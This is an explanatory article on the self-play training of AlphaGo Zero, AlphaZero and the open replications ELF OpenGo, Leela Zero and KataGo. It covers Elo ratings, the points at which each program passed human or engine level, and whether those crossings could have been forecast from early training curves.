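# Training curves of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and their open replications: could their rise past human level have been predicted?

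## How self-play programs learn and how their strength is rated

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, described in two papers in late 2017. Both started with the rules of the game and random moves, and improved by self-play, learning only from games against themselves. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, in which two players place stones on a 19×19 board to surround territory. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and return to the board. Both papers graph playing strength during training, which rises within hours or days from random play to above the strongest opponents DeepMind chose for comparison. Three open projects, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo, later achieved the same result. These runs left an unusually full record of programs passing human level, so they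 are a good test of whether anyone could have predicted it from the early part of a training curve or from a smaller run.

### Go, chess and shogi before October 2017

Machines had already beaten the best humans at all three games. In chess, Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, and engines kept improving for two decades. They scored positions with rules that experts had written and tuned, and searched tens of millions of positions a second. Shogi programs of the same design had "only recently defeated human champions", according to the AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Go came last. Its best programs played at the level of a strong amateur until *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) presented the first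 AlphaGo, which won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. People in the field had thought such a win was at least a decade away.

Five programs serve as a basis of comparison for those that followed. Elmo's title in the table comes from the list of results in Takizawa (2024), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*.

| Program | Game | Best-known result | Design |
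|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Go | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Learned from human games, then from games against itself |
| AlphaGo Lee | Go | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | Similar, with larger networks |
| AlphaGo Master | Go | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017; beat Ke Jie, the world number one, that May | AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, but with a start from human games and some handmade inputs |
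| Stockfish | Chess | Won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship | Handwritten evaluation and fast search |
| Elmo | Shogi | Won the World Computer Shogi Championship, May 2017 | Same approach as Stockfish |

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero consists of a neural network and a search procedure, and training uses each to improve the other. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, and AlphaZero uses it with small changes.

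The network takes as input a position *s*, which includes the stones now on the board, the seven previous positions, and whose turn it is. It outputs a list **p** of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, as a first guess at the move. It also outputs a number *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move. Before training, the network's weights θ (its adjustable numbers) are random, so its play is random too.

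Next comes the lookahead, Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree of possible continuations in small steps called simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree from the current position, and at every branch takes the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here *Q* is the average of the network's evaluations of the positions explored after the move, *P* is the probability the network assigns to the move, and *N* is the number of simulations that have taken it so far. The constant *c* sets how much the search explores. A move with a high *P* and few visits scores well at first. As its visits increase, the second term shrinks and the score depends mostly on *Q*. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the averages of all the moves the simulation took to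 get there. In training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, taking about 0.4 seconds, and AlphaZero ran 800.

The search then converts the visit counts into a second list of probabilities, **π**. In the simplest setting, **π** is each move's share of the visits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network gives move A 80% and move B 20%, but the positions that follow A keep turning out badly. The search might spend 400 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. **π** would then give A 25% and B 75%, reversing the network's initial preference.

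The program plays a whole game like this, with the same network on both sides. For the first 30 moves, it picks each move at random in proportion to the visits each option received, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move. Added noise gives every legal move a chance of being tried. At the end, the program determines the winner from the rules of the game and stores a record (*s*, **π**, *z*) for each position, where *z* is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero also uses *z* = 0 for draws.

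Each training step draws a batch of 2,048 stored positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the weights to move **p** towards **π** and *v* towards *z*. Every 1,000 steps, AlphaGo Zero saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network that DeepMind could test separately. If the checkpoint beat the current best one in a test match, it took over generating games. This rule is known as gating, and AlphaZero dropped it. The loop then repeats. The first full run of AlphaGo Zero used a network of 20 blocks of layers and went through 4.9 million games and 700,000 steps in three days. The second used 40 blocks and went through 29 million games and 3.1 million steps in 40 days.

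The program improves because its search usually finds better moves than the network alone, which gives the network slightly better play to copy. The result stored for each game is the real one under the rules, which provides a check on the network's evaluations. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on the subject, attributes the speed of learning partly to the opponent always being exactly as strong as the learner. The examples therefore run from easy to hard, as in a school curriculum, and a network learns faster from examples in that order.

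### The loss function

A single formula, the loss, measures how far the network is from its targets, and each training step changes the weights so as to lower it:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network's prediction *v* is 0.5, the term is 0.25 when the player wins and 2.25 when the player loses.

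The second compares the two lists of move probabilities. It is minus the sum, over all moves, of π times the logarithm of *p*, and for a given **π** it is smallest when **p** equals **π**. In the invented example it starts at 1.26 and can fall to 0.56, when the network gives A 25% and B 75%. It can reach zero only if the search puts all its visits on one move.

The last term is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero, and unrelated to the *c* of the search). It keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise individual games.

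A checkpoint has to play games for its strength to be measured. The training loss is not a reliable measure because its targets change as the network improves. A stronger network leads to a stronger search and harder games, so the loss can stay flat while play improves. Agreement with human experts is no better a measure. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players, and on a set of professional games it picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network, but the self-play program still beat it.

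### The Elo rating

The usual way to turn game results into a measure of strength is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each player gets one number, and the difference *d* between two players' numbers gives the score that the first can expect against the second, with a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should take about 76% of the points.

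In DeepMind's final tournament, played at five seconds a move, the 40-day AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Lee 3,739. The 1,446-point gap implies an expected score above 99.9% for AlphaGo Zero, or roughly one loss in 4,100 games, because 10^(−1,446/400) is about 0.00024. A tournament of ordinary length is too short to check this directly, so the estimate depends on the formula and on opponents of intermediate strength that link the two programs. Smaller gaps are easier to check. AlphaGo Master rated 4,858, and the 327-point gap implies a score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero. In a separate match at two hours a side, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master.

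(Anyone who looks the formula up in the AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero paper will find *e* where the 10 should be. With *e*, a 200-point lead would be worth only 62%, whereas the AlphaGo Zero paper itself equates 200 points with 75%. DeepMind's paper on a successor program, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), prints the 10, so the *e* is almost certainly a slip.)

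A program called BayesElo estimates the set of ratings that best fits all the results of a tournament. Because the formula uses only the differences between ratings, adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing, so someone has to fix the scale. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which rates programs that play the video game StarCraft II, does this by setting one reference opponent at 1,000. It also notes that a player that wins every game has no finite rating, and that the remedy is to find stronger opponents.

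Ratings from separate pools of players cannot be compared. Matthew Lai's thesis on a self-taught chess engine, *Giraffe* (2015), gives the world champion Magnus Carlsen's rating as 2,853 and puts the best engines above 3,200, but notes that people and engines had played too few official games to link the two scales. The problem is worse for a program that has played only itself. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (2026), which trained a small self-play program on a Viking board game, reports a final rating 1,235 points above random play and states that this number is meaningful only within its own pool. Such a rating, calculated only from games between checkpoints of one run, is a self-play Elo. An anchored rating also uses games against fixed outside opponents. DeepMind's curves use both kinds of game because ratings from self-play alone come out too high.

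Draws also distort the Elo scale. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its 100-game match with Stockfish. Its 64% score corresponds to an Elo difference of only 100 points. The AlphaZero paper notes that draws make chess ratings closer together, so a 100-point gain in chess is not equivalent to a 100-point gain in Go.

### What a training curve plots

A training curve shows the Elo rating of successive checkpoints, from the initial random network to the final one. Horizontal lines mark the ratings of the yardstick programs. A crossing is the point where the curve first rises above one of these lines.

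Each point on a training curve rates a checkpoint playing with a fixed amount of search, and the rating depends heavily on that amount. DeepMind entered AlphaGo Zero's final network in its tournament without search, playing whichever move the network gave the highest probability. It rated 3,055, more than 2,100 points below the full program and slightly below AlphaGo Fan. A curve for that run's networks without search would therefore end below even the weakest version of AlphaGo. Search time also varies between graphs. The programs had 0.4 seconds per move for AlphaGo Zero's curves, one second for AlphaZero's, and five seconds in the final tournament.

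The horizontal axis also varies, with AlphaGo Zero's curves plotted against hours or days and AlphaZero's against training steps. All three AlphaZero runs lasted 700,000 steps, which took 9 hours in chess, 12 in shogi and 34 in Go, so the same distance along the axis represents quite different lengths of time in the three games.

### Smooth and forecastable

To call such a curve "predictable" can mean two things, and they need separate evidence.

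On a smooth training curve, each checkpoint is close in strength to the one before, with no leaps or collapses. The AlphaGo Zero paper says that learning "progressed smoothly throughout training", without the oscillations and sudden forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect. The self-play loop gives some reason to expect this, since each round trains the network only to match its own search. DeepMind's announcement of the program, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), says that performance rises "by a small amount" in each iteration. The published curve is not a first attempt, because the team had already tuned the search settings on a network from a preliminary run.

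The other meaning is that the curve is forecastable, so that someone who sees only its early part can say, within a useful margin, when it will reach a given level. Smoothness does not guarantee this. For example, two invented runs both start at zero and gain 200 points an hour at first, with gains that shrink steadily as each run nears its ceiling. The first has a ceiling of 4,000 points and follows 4,000 × (1 − e^(−t/20)), with *t* in hours; the second has a ceiling of 6,000 and follows 6,000 × (1 − e^(−t/30)). After five hours they stand at 885 and 921, a gap that could easily go undetected in a modest number of test games. Yet the second passes 4,500 points after about 42 hours, and the first never does. Both curves are smooth, but their early hours hold little information about the ceiling, which the forecaster needs to know.

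A jagged training curve can also be predictable. If a program's strength jumped each time its operators reduced the size of the training steps, and they did so on a schedule fixed in advance, anyone with the schedule could predict when the next jump would come.

Forecasting when a program will reach human level also requires knowing which rating on its self-play Elo scale corresponds to human level. Self-play games alone can't establish that rating, however regular the climb from random play. Finding it requires games against people, or against programs that have played people.

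## What counts as superhuman, and when DeepMind's programs got there

DeepMind's papers on AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero include no games against people. Both programs are considered superhuman because they beat other programs, some slightly stronger than the best humans and some much stronger. The training time a run needed to become superhuman therefore depends on which opponent is used as the threshold and how much time the program gets per move.

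### Three milestones

The simplest test is a match against top professionals, which AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master both passed. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is only moderate evidence on its own, because a program exactly as strong as he was would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Master's 60–0 record is much stronger evidence, because even a program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than 5% of the time.

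A program can also pass human level indirectly, by beating a program that has beaten a champion. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did this in Go, measured against AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol.

In chess and shogi, DeepMind compared AlphaZero with the best existing engines, Stockfish and Elmo, which was a harder test. Stockfish was already much stronger than the human world champion. The margin was smaller in shogi, where engines had overtaken people much later. DeepMind reported when AlphaZero passed each engine, but not when it passed the best human at either game, which must have been earlier.

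AlphaZero's chess graph does little to show when the program passed the best human players. Silver and colleagues drew Stockfish's line at a publicly available rating, but engine and human rating scales are barely linked, so a line for Magnus Carlsen can't be placed on the graph reliably.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

AlphaGo Zero's best-known curve comes from the three-day run with the 20-block network. It starts far below zero on DeepMind's scale, climbs steeply for about a day, then rises slowly until the end.

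Sample games in Silver and colleagues' paper show how AlphaGo Zero played as its rating rose. After 3 hours of training it chased captures greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of life and death (which groups of stones can escape capture). By 70 hours it was fighting several battles at once, in a game that White won by half a point. It learned some things in a different order from humans. Most notably, it was late to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early. It overtook the network trained on human games within 24 hours and AlphaGo Lee after 36.

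A rough calculation shows that the curve DeepMind described as smooth flattened in the second half of training. The program gained more than 3,700 rating points in the first 36 hours, an average of over 100 an hour. Uberdude, in a 2018 Go forum thread titled *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, read the program's final rating off DeepMind's graphs as about 4,350. That leaves about 600 points for the other 36 hours, or about 17 an hour.

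AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee halfway through its training run, at about 350,000 steps if the steps were evenly spaced in time. DeepMind cut the learning rate tenfold at 400,000 steps and again at 600,000. On the same assumption, the first cut came about five hours after AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, so the cuts could not have caused this.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was only about level with AlphaGo Lee. It won their match 100–0 using the 72-hour network, which was some 600 Elo points stronger. Each program had two hours per game.

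The best human's place on this curve is less certain. Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo Zero "quickly surpassed human level" but didn't say when. Uberdude treated DeepMind's scale as an extension of the one on goratings.org, which rates professionals, and put the top human at about 3,600, roughly 140 points below AlphaGo Lee. A flattening curve climbs faster before a given point than after it, so AlphaGo Zero must have been gaining at least 17 points an hour as it approached AlphaGo Lee's rating. It would have gained the last 140 points in eight hours or less, and so passed the best human between 28 and 36 hours into training.

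That estimate is rough because the 3,600 is a forum member's round number and few games connect the scale to human players. DeepMind used two five-game matches for this, AlphaGo Fan against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee against Lee Sedol.

The 40-day run started again from random play with a 40-block network. Its curve has the same shape, stretched over a longer time. It passes AlphaGo Lee's line within the first few days and AlphaGo Master's roughly halfway through, then gains a few hundred points over the remaining weeks. This is the only one of DeepMind's self-play runs in Go that clearly passed both the best existing program and one that had beaten a champion.

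The ratings describe even games, and a program can be far above human level in those without being able to give a professional many handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker player places on the board before the game starts. When another member of the forum tried to convert the final rating gap into handicap stones, Uberdude compared it to "converting apples to volts". The example was Leela Zero, an open replication, which had crushed the professional Haylee in an even game and again when giving two stones. With three stones Haylee won easily, because the program started to play absurd moves.

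### AlphaZero's runs in chess and shogi

AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours and 300,000 training steps, 43% of the way through its chess run. In shogi it passed Elmo after about 2 hours and 110,000 steps, 16% of the way through. These figures appear in both the 2017 preprint (a draft released before peer review) and the journal article published a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues.

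Both curves rise steeply and then bend, but they bend at different heights relative to the opponent. The chess curve flattens close to Stockfish's line and stays a little above it. In the journal article's match of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, a score of 57%, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 points. The preprint's 100-game match gave a lead of 100. On either figure, AlphaZero gained little in chess during the 400,000 steps after the crossing. The shogi program went on to win 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a lead of about 400 points. (These are approximate comparisons, since the matches allowed much more thinking time than the curves, and draws squeeze the chess ratings together.)

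The four-hour figure in chess is sensitive to Stockfish's exact rating because AlphaZero's curve was nearly flat when it crossed that level. Against a Stockfish 50 points stronger, AlphaZero might have needed most of the run to catch up. The two-hour figure in shogi is less sensitive because the curve was still clearly rising at the crossing. The fully trained chess program did have some margin over Stockfish, however, and it also won matches against a January 2018 version and a version with a strong library of prepared openings.

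The table gathers the crossings, with the thinking time that each program had when DeepMind rated its checkpoints.

| Run | Opponent passed | Time | Training steps | Thinking time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | About 350,000 (estimated) | 0.4 seconds |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | AlphaGo Master | Roughly halfway through 40 days | Not stated | 0.4 seconds |
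| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | 1 second |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | About 2 hours | 110,000 | 1 second |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2017 figures | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | 1 second |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2018 figures | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 74,000 | 1 second |

### Eight hours or thirty in Go

The last two rows describe the same achievement. Strangely, it comes after more hours but fewer training steps in the journal article than in the preprint.

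In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a post to a computer Go mailing list, Hiroshi Yamashita compared the training statistics in the two versions of the AlphaZero paper. The listed length of the full Go run had changed from 34 hours to 13 days, and the number of games from 21 million to 140 million. The chess and shogi entries were the same. Yamashita asked whether the new Go numbers were a typo.

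The differences between the preprint and the journal article are almost certainly not mistakes, because each set of figures is consistent. In the preprint, 165,000 steps are 24% of a 34-hour run, or about 8 hours. In the journal article, 74,000 steps are 11% of a 13-day run, or about 33 hours, close to the 30 that DeepMind gives. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), repeats both the 30 hours and the 13 days. Most likely, DeepMind trained AlphaZero on Go a second time and published the new results.

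The main text of the journal article does not explain the change, but it mentions two differences in the set-up. The schedule for reducing the size of the weight changes now varied between games, whereas in the preprint only the exploration noise did. The article also lists 16 chips for training the network instead of 64. Having fewer chips could slow the training steps, but it is probably not the main reason, because the article gives the same 16 chips for chess and shogi, whose times did not change. In *AlphaZero*, a comment posted to Reddit when the article came out, gwern summed up the new version as "trained for longer". The new run took more hours and used more games, but both runs lasted 700,000 steps.

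The number of games explains most of the difference. The program played at broadly similar speeds in both runs, about 620,000 games an hour in the first and 450,000 in the second, but it took a training step for every 30 new games in the first run and every 200 in the second. Steps therefore came much more slowly in the second run, and each drew on a pool of games that had been refreshed more often. This may be why the second run needed fewer steps, though DeepMind published no experiment separating this cause from the new schedule.

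AlphaGo Zero's 20-block run passed the same opponent, so it can be included in the comparison. The figures for positions and games below are based on an assumed even pace within each run and on steps of 2,048 positions for AlphaGo Zero and 4,096 for AlphaZero.

| Run, up to the crossing with AlphaGo Lee | Hours | Steps | Positions used in training | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 36 | 350,000 | 720 million | 2.5 million |
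| AlphaZero, 2017 figures | 8 | 165,000 | 680 million | 5 million |
| AlphaZero, 2018 figures | 30 | 74,000 | 300 million | 15 million |

AlphaZero's first run passed AlphaGo Lee in the fewest hours, its second in the fewest steps, and AlphaGo Zero in the fewest games. AlphaGo Zero needed fewer games partly because it ran twice as many simulations per move as AlphaZero and, unlike AlphaZero, rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from one. A forecaster who used one run's step count to predict the next would have been off by a factor of two or more, even though the company, the game and the basic method were the same.

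The AlphaZero of 2018 trained on nearly seven times as many games as the AlphaZero of 2017 but showed no sign of being much stronger. The 2017 version won 60 of 100 games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and the 2018 version won 61%. The time limits had changed, and 100 games are too few to reliably detect a difference of several dozen Elo points, so the extra games may still have brought a smaller improvement.

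Thirty hours is the better figure to quote for AlphaZero in Go. It comes from the peer-reviewed article, which DeepMind presented as confirming and updating the preliminary results. If passing AlphaGo Lee is the test for Go, this figure contradicts the claim in the preprint's abstract that AlphaZero became superhuman at all three games within 24 hours. The journal article's abstract does not include that claim.

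AlphaGo Lee, though it had beaten a champion, was also an easier target than Stockfish or Elmo. It was 21 months old by the time of the preprint, and AlphaGo Master had far surpassed it. DeepMind's announcement describes AlphaZero as the strongest player in history at each game, but its test opponent in Go was the AlphaGo Zero of the three-day run. Uberdude estimated from that match that AlphaZero stood at about 4,500. Adding the 78 points implied by its 61% score to its opponent's 4,350 gives slightly less, around 4,430. Both figures are well below Master's 4,858 and the 5,185 of the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had not tried to match those two programs, which trained for about 100 times as long, according to a footnote in the preprint. So AlphaZero passed the best existing engine in chess and shogi, but probably not in Go.

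### How much the answer depends on search

AlphaGo Zero's checkpoints passed their opponents using about as much search as in training games, while AlphaZero's used far more. In chess, AlphaZero could search between 60,000 and 80,000 positions in one second on DeepMind's test machine, compared with 800 simulations per move in training games. The player that passed Stockfish after four hours of training was therefore searching 75 to 100 times as much as the player that generated the training games.

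In the journal article, Silver and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time directly by cutting the trained programs' time but not their opponents'. The chess program still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the time. The shogi program won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of the time, compared with 91.2% at full time. So after the same 12 hours of training, the same shogi network could be far stronger than the world champion program or about level with it, depending on how long it had to think.

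Without search, even a network from a long training run can be weaker than the best humans. The network from AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run had a rating of 3,055 without search. By Uberdude's figures, that is about Fan Hui's level and more than 500 points below the top human.

In between, AlphaZero's strength is uncertain. One estimate puts a later copy of AlphaZero, playing Go with 800 simulations a move, somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. The range is wide because this copy had no recorded games against people, so its strength had to be inferred from its results against other programs, including GnuGo and Pachi, which are much weaker. It is therefore unclear whether AlphaZero was superhuman in the games it trained on, even if it was clearly superhuman with a second or more to think.

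A similar estimate shows that the same late KataGo network can be weaker or stronger than the best humans, depending on how much it searches. With no search it plays like a weak professional, and with 8 simulations a move it would rank among the world's top 500. Beyond about 128 simulations a move it is stronger than any human. The estimate adds up rating differences along a chain of programs, so an error in any link would shift these levels.

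## The open replications and when they passed the same levels

DeepMind published graphs, tables and sample games from its runs but did not release the networks, so nobody outside the company can test AlphaZero's hour-20 checkpoint against a new opponent or with more time per move. The open projects released their networks, and usually their code and training games too, so anyone can still test a network from a given stage of training years later.

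Such tests have already led to the correction of one published result. When Facebook announced its Go program ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, it reported a score of 200–0 against Leela Zero, the strongest public program of the time. Leela Zero's developers pointed out a problem, and Facebook found that its set-up had given their program less time than intended. Facebook reran the match with equal time, and the next day Tian and Zitnick (2018) replaced the score with 198–2 in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*. The change is small, but no outsider could have checked AlphaZero's match with AlphaGo Zero in the same way.

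Open networks also allow comparisons between runs. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), the KataGo paper, used about 21,000 games to place networks from KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo on one scale. DeepMind's runs can't be added to that scale.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook's AI lab began ELF OpenGo in early 2018 to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. The lab trained two networks, a prototype in April 2018 and a replacement that started again from random play. The published training curve comes from the replacement, although it was the prototype that played the match against professionals.

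The prototype had 20 blocks of 224 channels. It played Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, who ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The program ran on a single GPU and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations. It did not search during its opponents' turns. The humans had no time limit. Most games lasted three or four hours, and one took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning. The program led 14–0 at the announcement and finished 20–0, with five games against each player.

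This is the best evidence from games against humans for any of the open programs. A program with an 86% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row only about 5% of the time, so the prototype, with that amount of search, was probably at least 300 Elo points stronger than these four players.

However, the match doesn't show when the prototype passed human level, because the prototype has no usable training history. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) call its method an experimental hybrid of AlphaGo Zero's and AlphaZero's. Because they changed the code during training, they describe the network as not reproducible and give no further details.

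The main run is much better documented. Its network had 20 blocks and 256 channels, the same size as AlphaZero's. It used 2,000 GPUs to play games and 8 more to train the network. Like AlphaZero, it dropped gating, but it kept AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move. The run took 1.5 million training steps in about 16 days and produced around 20 million games. The learning rate fell tenfold after 500,000 steps and again after 1 million.

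Tian and colleagues say that this network was superhuman after nine days. It never played the professionals, so they infer this from its games against the prototype. The main run matched the prototype after roughly 1 million steps and was winning 60% of games against it by the end. Facebook's final release was the checkpoint from step 1.29 million, which was about 150 points stronger than the prototype. Facebook AI Research accurately described it as a completely retrained model that outperforms the bot with the 20–0 record, but it is easy to misread this as saying that the new network holds the record.

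The nine-day figure and the comparison with the prototype refer to slightly different points in training. At an even pace, the network would have reached about 840,000 steps on day 9 and one million late on day 11. A network slightly weaker than the prototype could still have been stronger than any human, so nine days may well be right or even an overestimate, but Tian and colleagues don't say which test the network passed on that day.

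The checkpoint tests also used less search than the prototype's games against the professionals, with 1,600 simulations per move instead of 80,000. Matching the prototype in these tests is good evidence that the new network would also have beaten the professionals with 80,000 simulations, but much weaker evidence that either network could have beaten them with 1,600.

Tian and colleagues also tested the main run against two weaker versions of the prototype, one they put at advanced amateur level and the other at the level of a typical professional. The run passed the professional-level version before it caught up with the full prototype, so it reached typical professional strength before day 11. They also judged that half as many steps at each learning rate would have given similar strength, so the run could have passed both versions sooner with a different schedule.

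### Leela Zero

Leela Zero was a volunteer project started by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had written successful chess and Go engines. He followed the AlphaGo Zero paper closely, including its gating rule. According to the Leela Zero project page, repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take an estimated 1,700 years. Pascutto therefore asked volunteers to generate games on their own computers and send them to a central server. He expected about ten people, as he recalled in the European Go Federation's *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), but usually had more than 500.

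The volunteers began on 10 November 2017 with a tiny network of one block and eight channels. The server promoted a new network if it won around 55% of about 400 games against the current best. Players refer to the promoted networks by number, which makes it possible to reconstruct a timeline.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November 2017 | Volunteers start generating games |
| 15 March 2018 | Leela Zero beats the professional Hajin Lee |
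| 25 April 2018 | Promotion of network 128, with 15 blocks of 192 channels |
| 2 May 2018 | Promotion of network 130; Facebook releases ELF OpenGo |
| 9 May 2018 | Promotion of network 136, which loses 94% of its games to ELF OpenGo |
| 24 May 2018 | Pascutto says that Leela Zero has surpassed humans |
| 15 February 2021 | The server closes, with a 40-block network as the last one |

The network numbers for April and May come from a dated list of promotions by Vargo (2018) in the forum thread *LZ's progression*. Thread members identify the 9 May network as number 136, and counting back through the list gives the others.

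The early part of this timeline is a poor guide to how fast the method can learn. Wu notes that bugs slowed learning during the first 10–15% of the run. The number of volunteers also varied from day to day, and the project enlarged its network several times, so the amount of training Leela Zero received in a month varied.

After four months, Leela Zero was beating professionals. Shine's *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul* reports that Yike, a Chinese Go platform, arranged games with a number of them, and that Leela Zero decisively beat many, including national champions. It also made some very amateurish mistakes. The article doesn't give a full list of results, so these games can't be used to calculate a rating.

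The game against Hajin Lee, the professional known online as Haylee, is better documented. Bonobo (2018) wrote in *Hajin Lee (Haylee) vs. Leela Zero, March 15, 21:00 UTC, OGS* that the program would run on four high-end gaming GPUs. Another member of the forum reported that it took about 10 seconds a move and examined 7,000 to 8,000 positions a second, or about 70,000 to 80,000 positions a move. This is close to what ELF OpenGo's prototype used against the Korean professionals. Leela Zero's win against one professional is weak evidence by itself, but together with the games on Yike, it makes it very likely that the program had reached professional strength by mid-March 2018, at least with this much search.

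It is harder to date when Leela Zero passed the best humans, because it never played a formal series against them. By 24 May Pascutto was "sure" it had passed them, but he cited no test and gave no date. KataGo's project history calls a KataGo network about as strong as Leela Zero's network 130 "just barely superhuman" at most. If that is right, Leela Zero reached human level at the start of May 2018, a little under six months into the run.

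ELF OpenGo's results can't confirm this. With 50 seconds a move for each side, its prototype won 980 games and lost 18 against network 128, which implies a lead of about 700 points. The prototype's lead over the professionals was probably at least 300 points, but they never won a game against it, so the results don't set an upper limit. Network 128 could therefore have been 400 points below the professionals or well above them.

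Leela Zero also stopped being a pure self-play run in early May. After Facebook released ELF OpenGo, the project began to train on that stronger network's games as well as its own. On 9 May, Vargo suspected that this had already helped. There had been six promotions in the six days from 4 to 9 May, compared with four in the previous twelve days. The project had changed another training setting at about the same time, so the faster pace may have had more than one cause. Wu thinks the ELF games probably made Leela Zero learn faster than it would have alone.

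Network 130 is a convenient place to stop. It was promoted on the day of Facebook's release, so the borrowed games can have had little or no effect on it. Later networks are still useful as test opponents, but their dates no longer show how quickly Leela Zero could improve from its own games alone.

The later increases in network size didn't bring steady gains. In 20-game matches reported in *LZ's progression*, network 167, which had 20 blocks, lost 5–15 to network 157, which had 15. Network 177, with 40 blocks, beat network 167 by 13–7. One forum member said the project moved to 40 blocks so quickly because the 20-block results were disappointing. Matches of 20 games are too short to measure these differences well, but participants in the *Leela Zero progress thread*, on another Go forum, also saw no initial improvement from the 20-block networks. An early 40-block network, trained on a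 mixture of ELF and Leela Zero games, was about as strong as ELF's second version.

By then the project's graph showed a self-play Elo between 12,000 and 13,400, which can't be compared with human ratings. One participant in the progress thread asked whether the program was securely superhuman, and another replied that it was mostly there, but that ladders still sometimes ruined its games. A third guessed that it was near AlphaGo Master, because it had played 11.4 million training games and DeepMind's curve had reached Master's level at a similar stage. That assumes the two runs learned the same amount from each game, which is doubtful given Leela Zero's early bugs, changing network size and borrowed data.

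Progress had slowed considerably by mid-2019. That June, *LZ's progression* reported that volunteers who replayed the public networks in longer tests had found a gain of only about 5 points per promotion since network 174.

### KataGo's private runs

David Wu developed KataGo while working at the trading firm Jane Street, which provided the computers for its early runs. KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but it isn't as strict a replication as ELF OpenGo or Leela Zero. Its network receives some Go-specific information as input, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. It learns to predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, as well as the winner.

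KataGo had three private training runs. The February 2019 run lasted seven days on up to 35 GPUs and ended at about the level of Leela Zero's network 130. The May and June 2019 run, the one described in Wu's paper, lasted 19 days on up to 28 GPUs and generated 4.2 million games.

The June run had four stages, each with a larger network than the last. While one network generated games, Wu trained the next larger network on the same data, and switched to it once its average loss had caught up. The table shows when each network finished its stage and the human level Wu assigned to its strongest checkpoint at 1,600 simulations per move.

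| Network | End of stage | Games so far | Wu's rough estimate of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, 96 channels | Day 0.75 | 0.4 million | Strong or top amateur |
| 10 blocks, 128 channels | Day 1.75 | 1.0 million | Strong professional |
| 15 blocks, 192 channels | Day 7.5 | 2.5 million | Superhuman |
| 20 blocks, 256 channels | Day 19 | 4.2 million | Superhuman |

KataGo passed the best humans somewhere between the second and third rows, so day 7.5 is the latest possible date. According to KataGo's project history, the June run overtook the February run after three and a half days. If the February run ended at a barely superhuman level, the June run passed the best humans at about day 3.5. It may have done so slightly later, since "up to just barely superhuman" could mean that the February network fell a little short.

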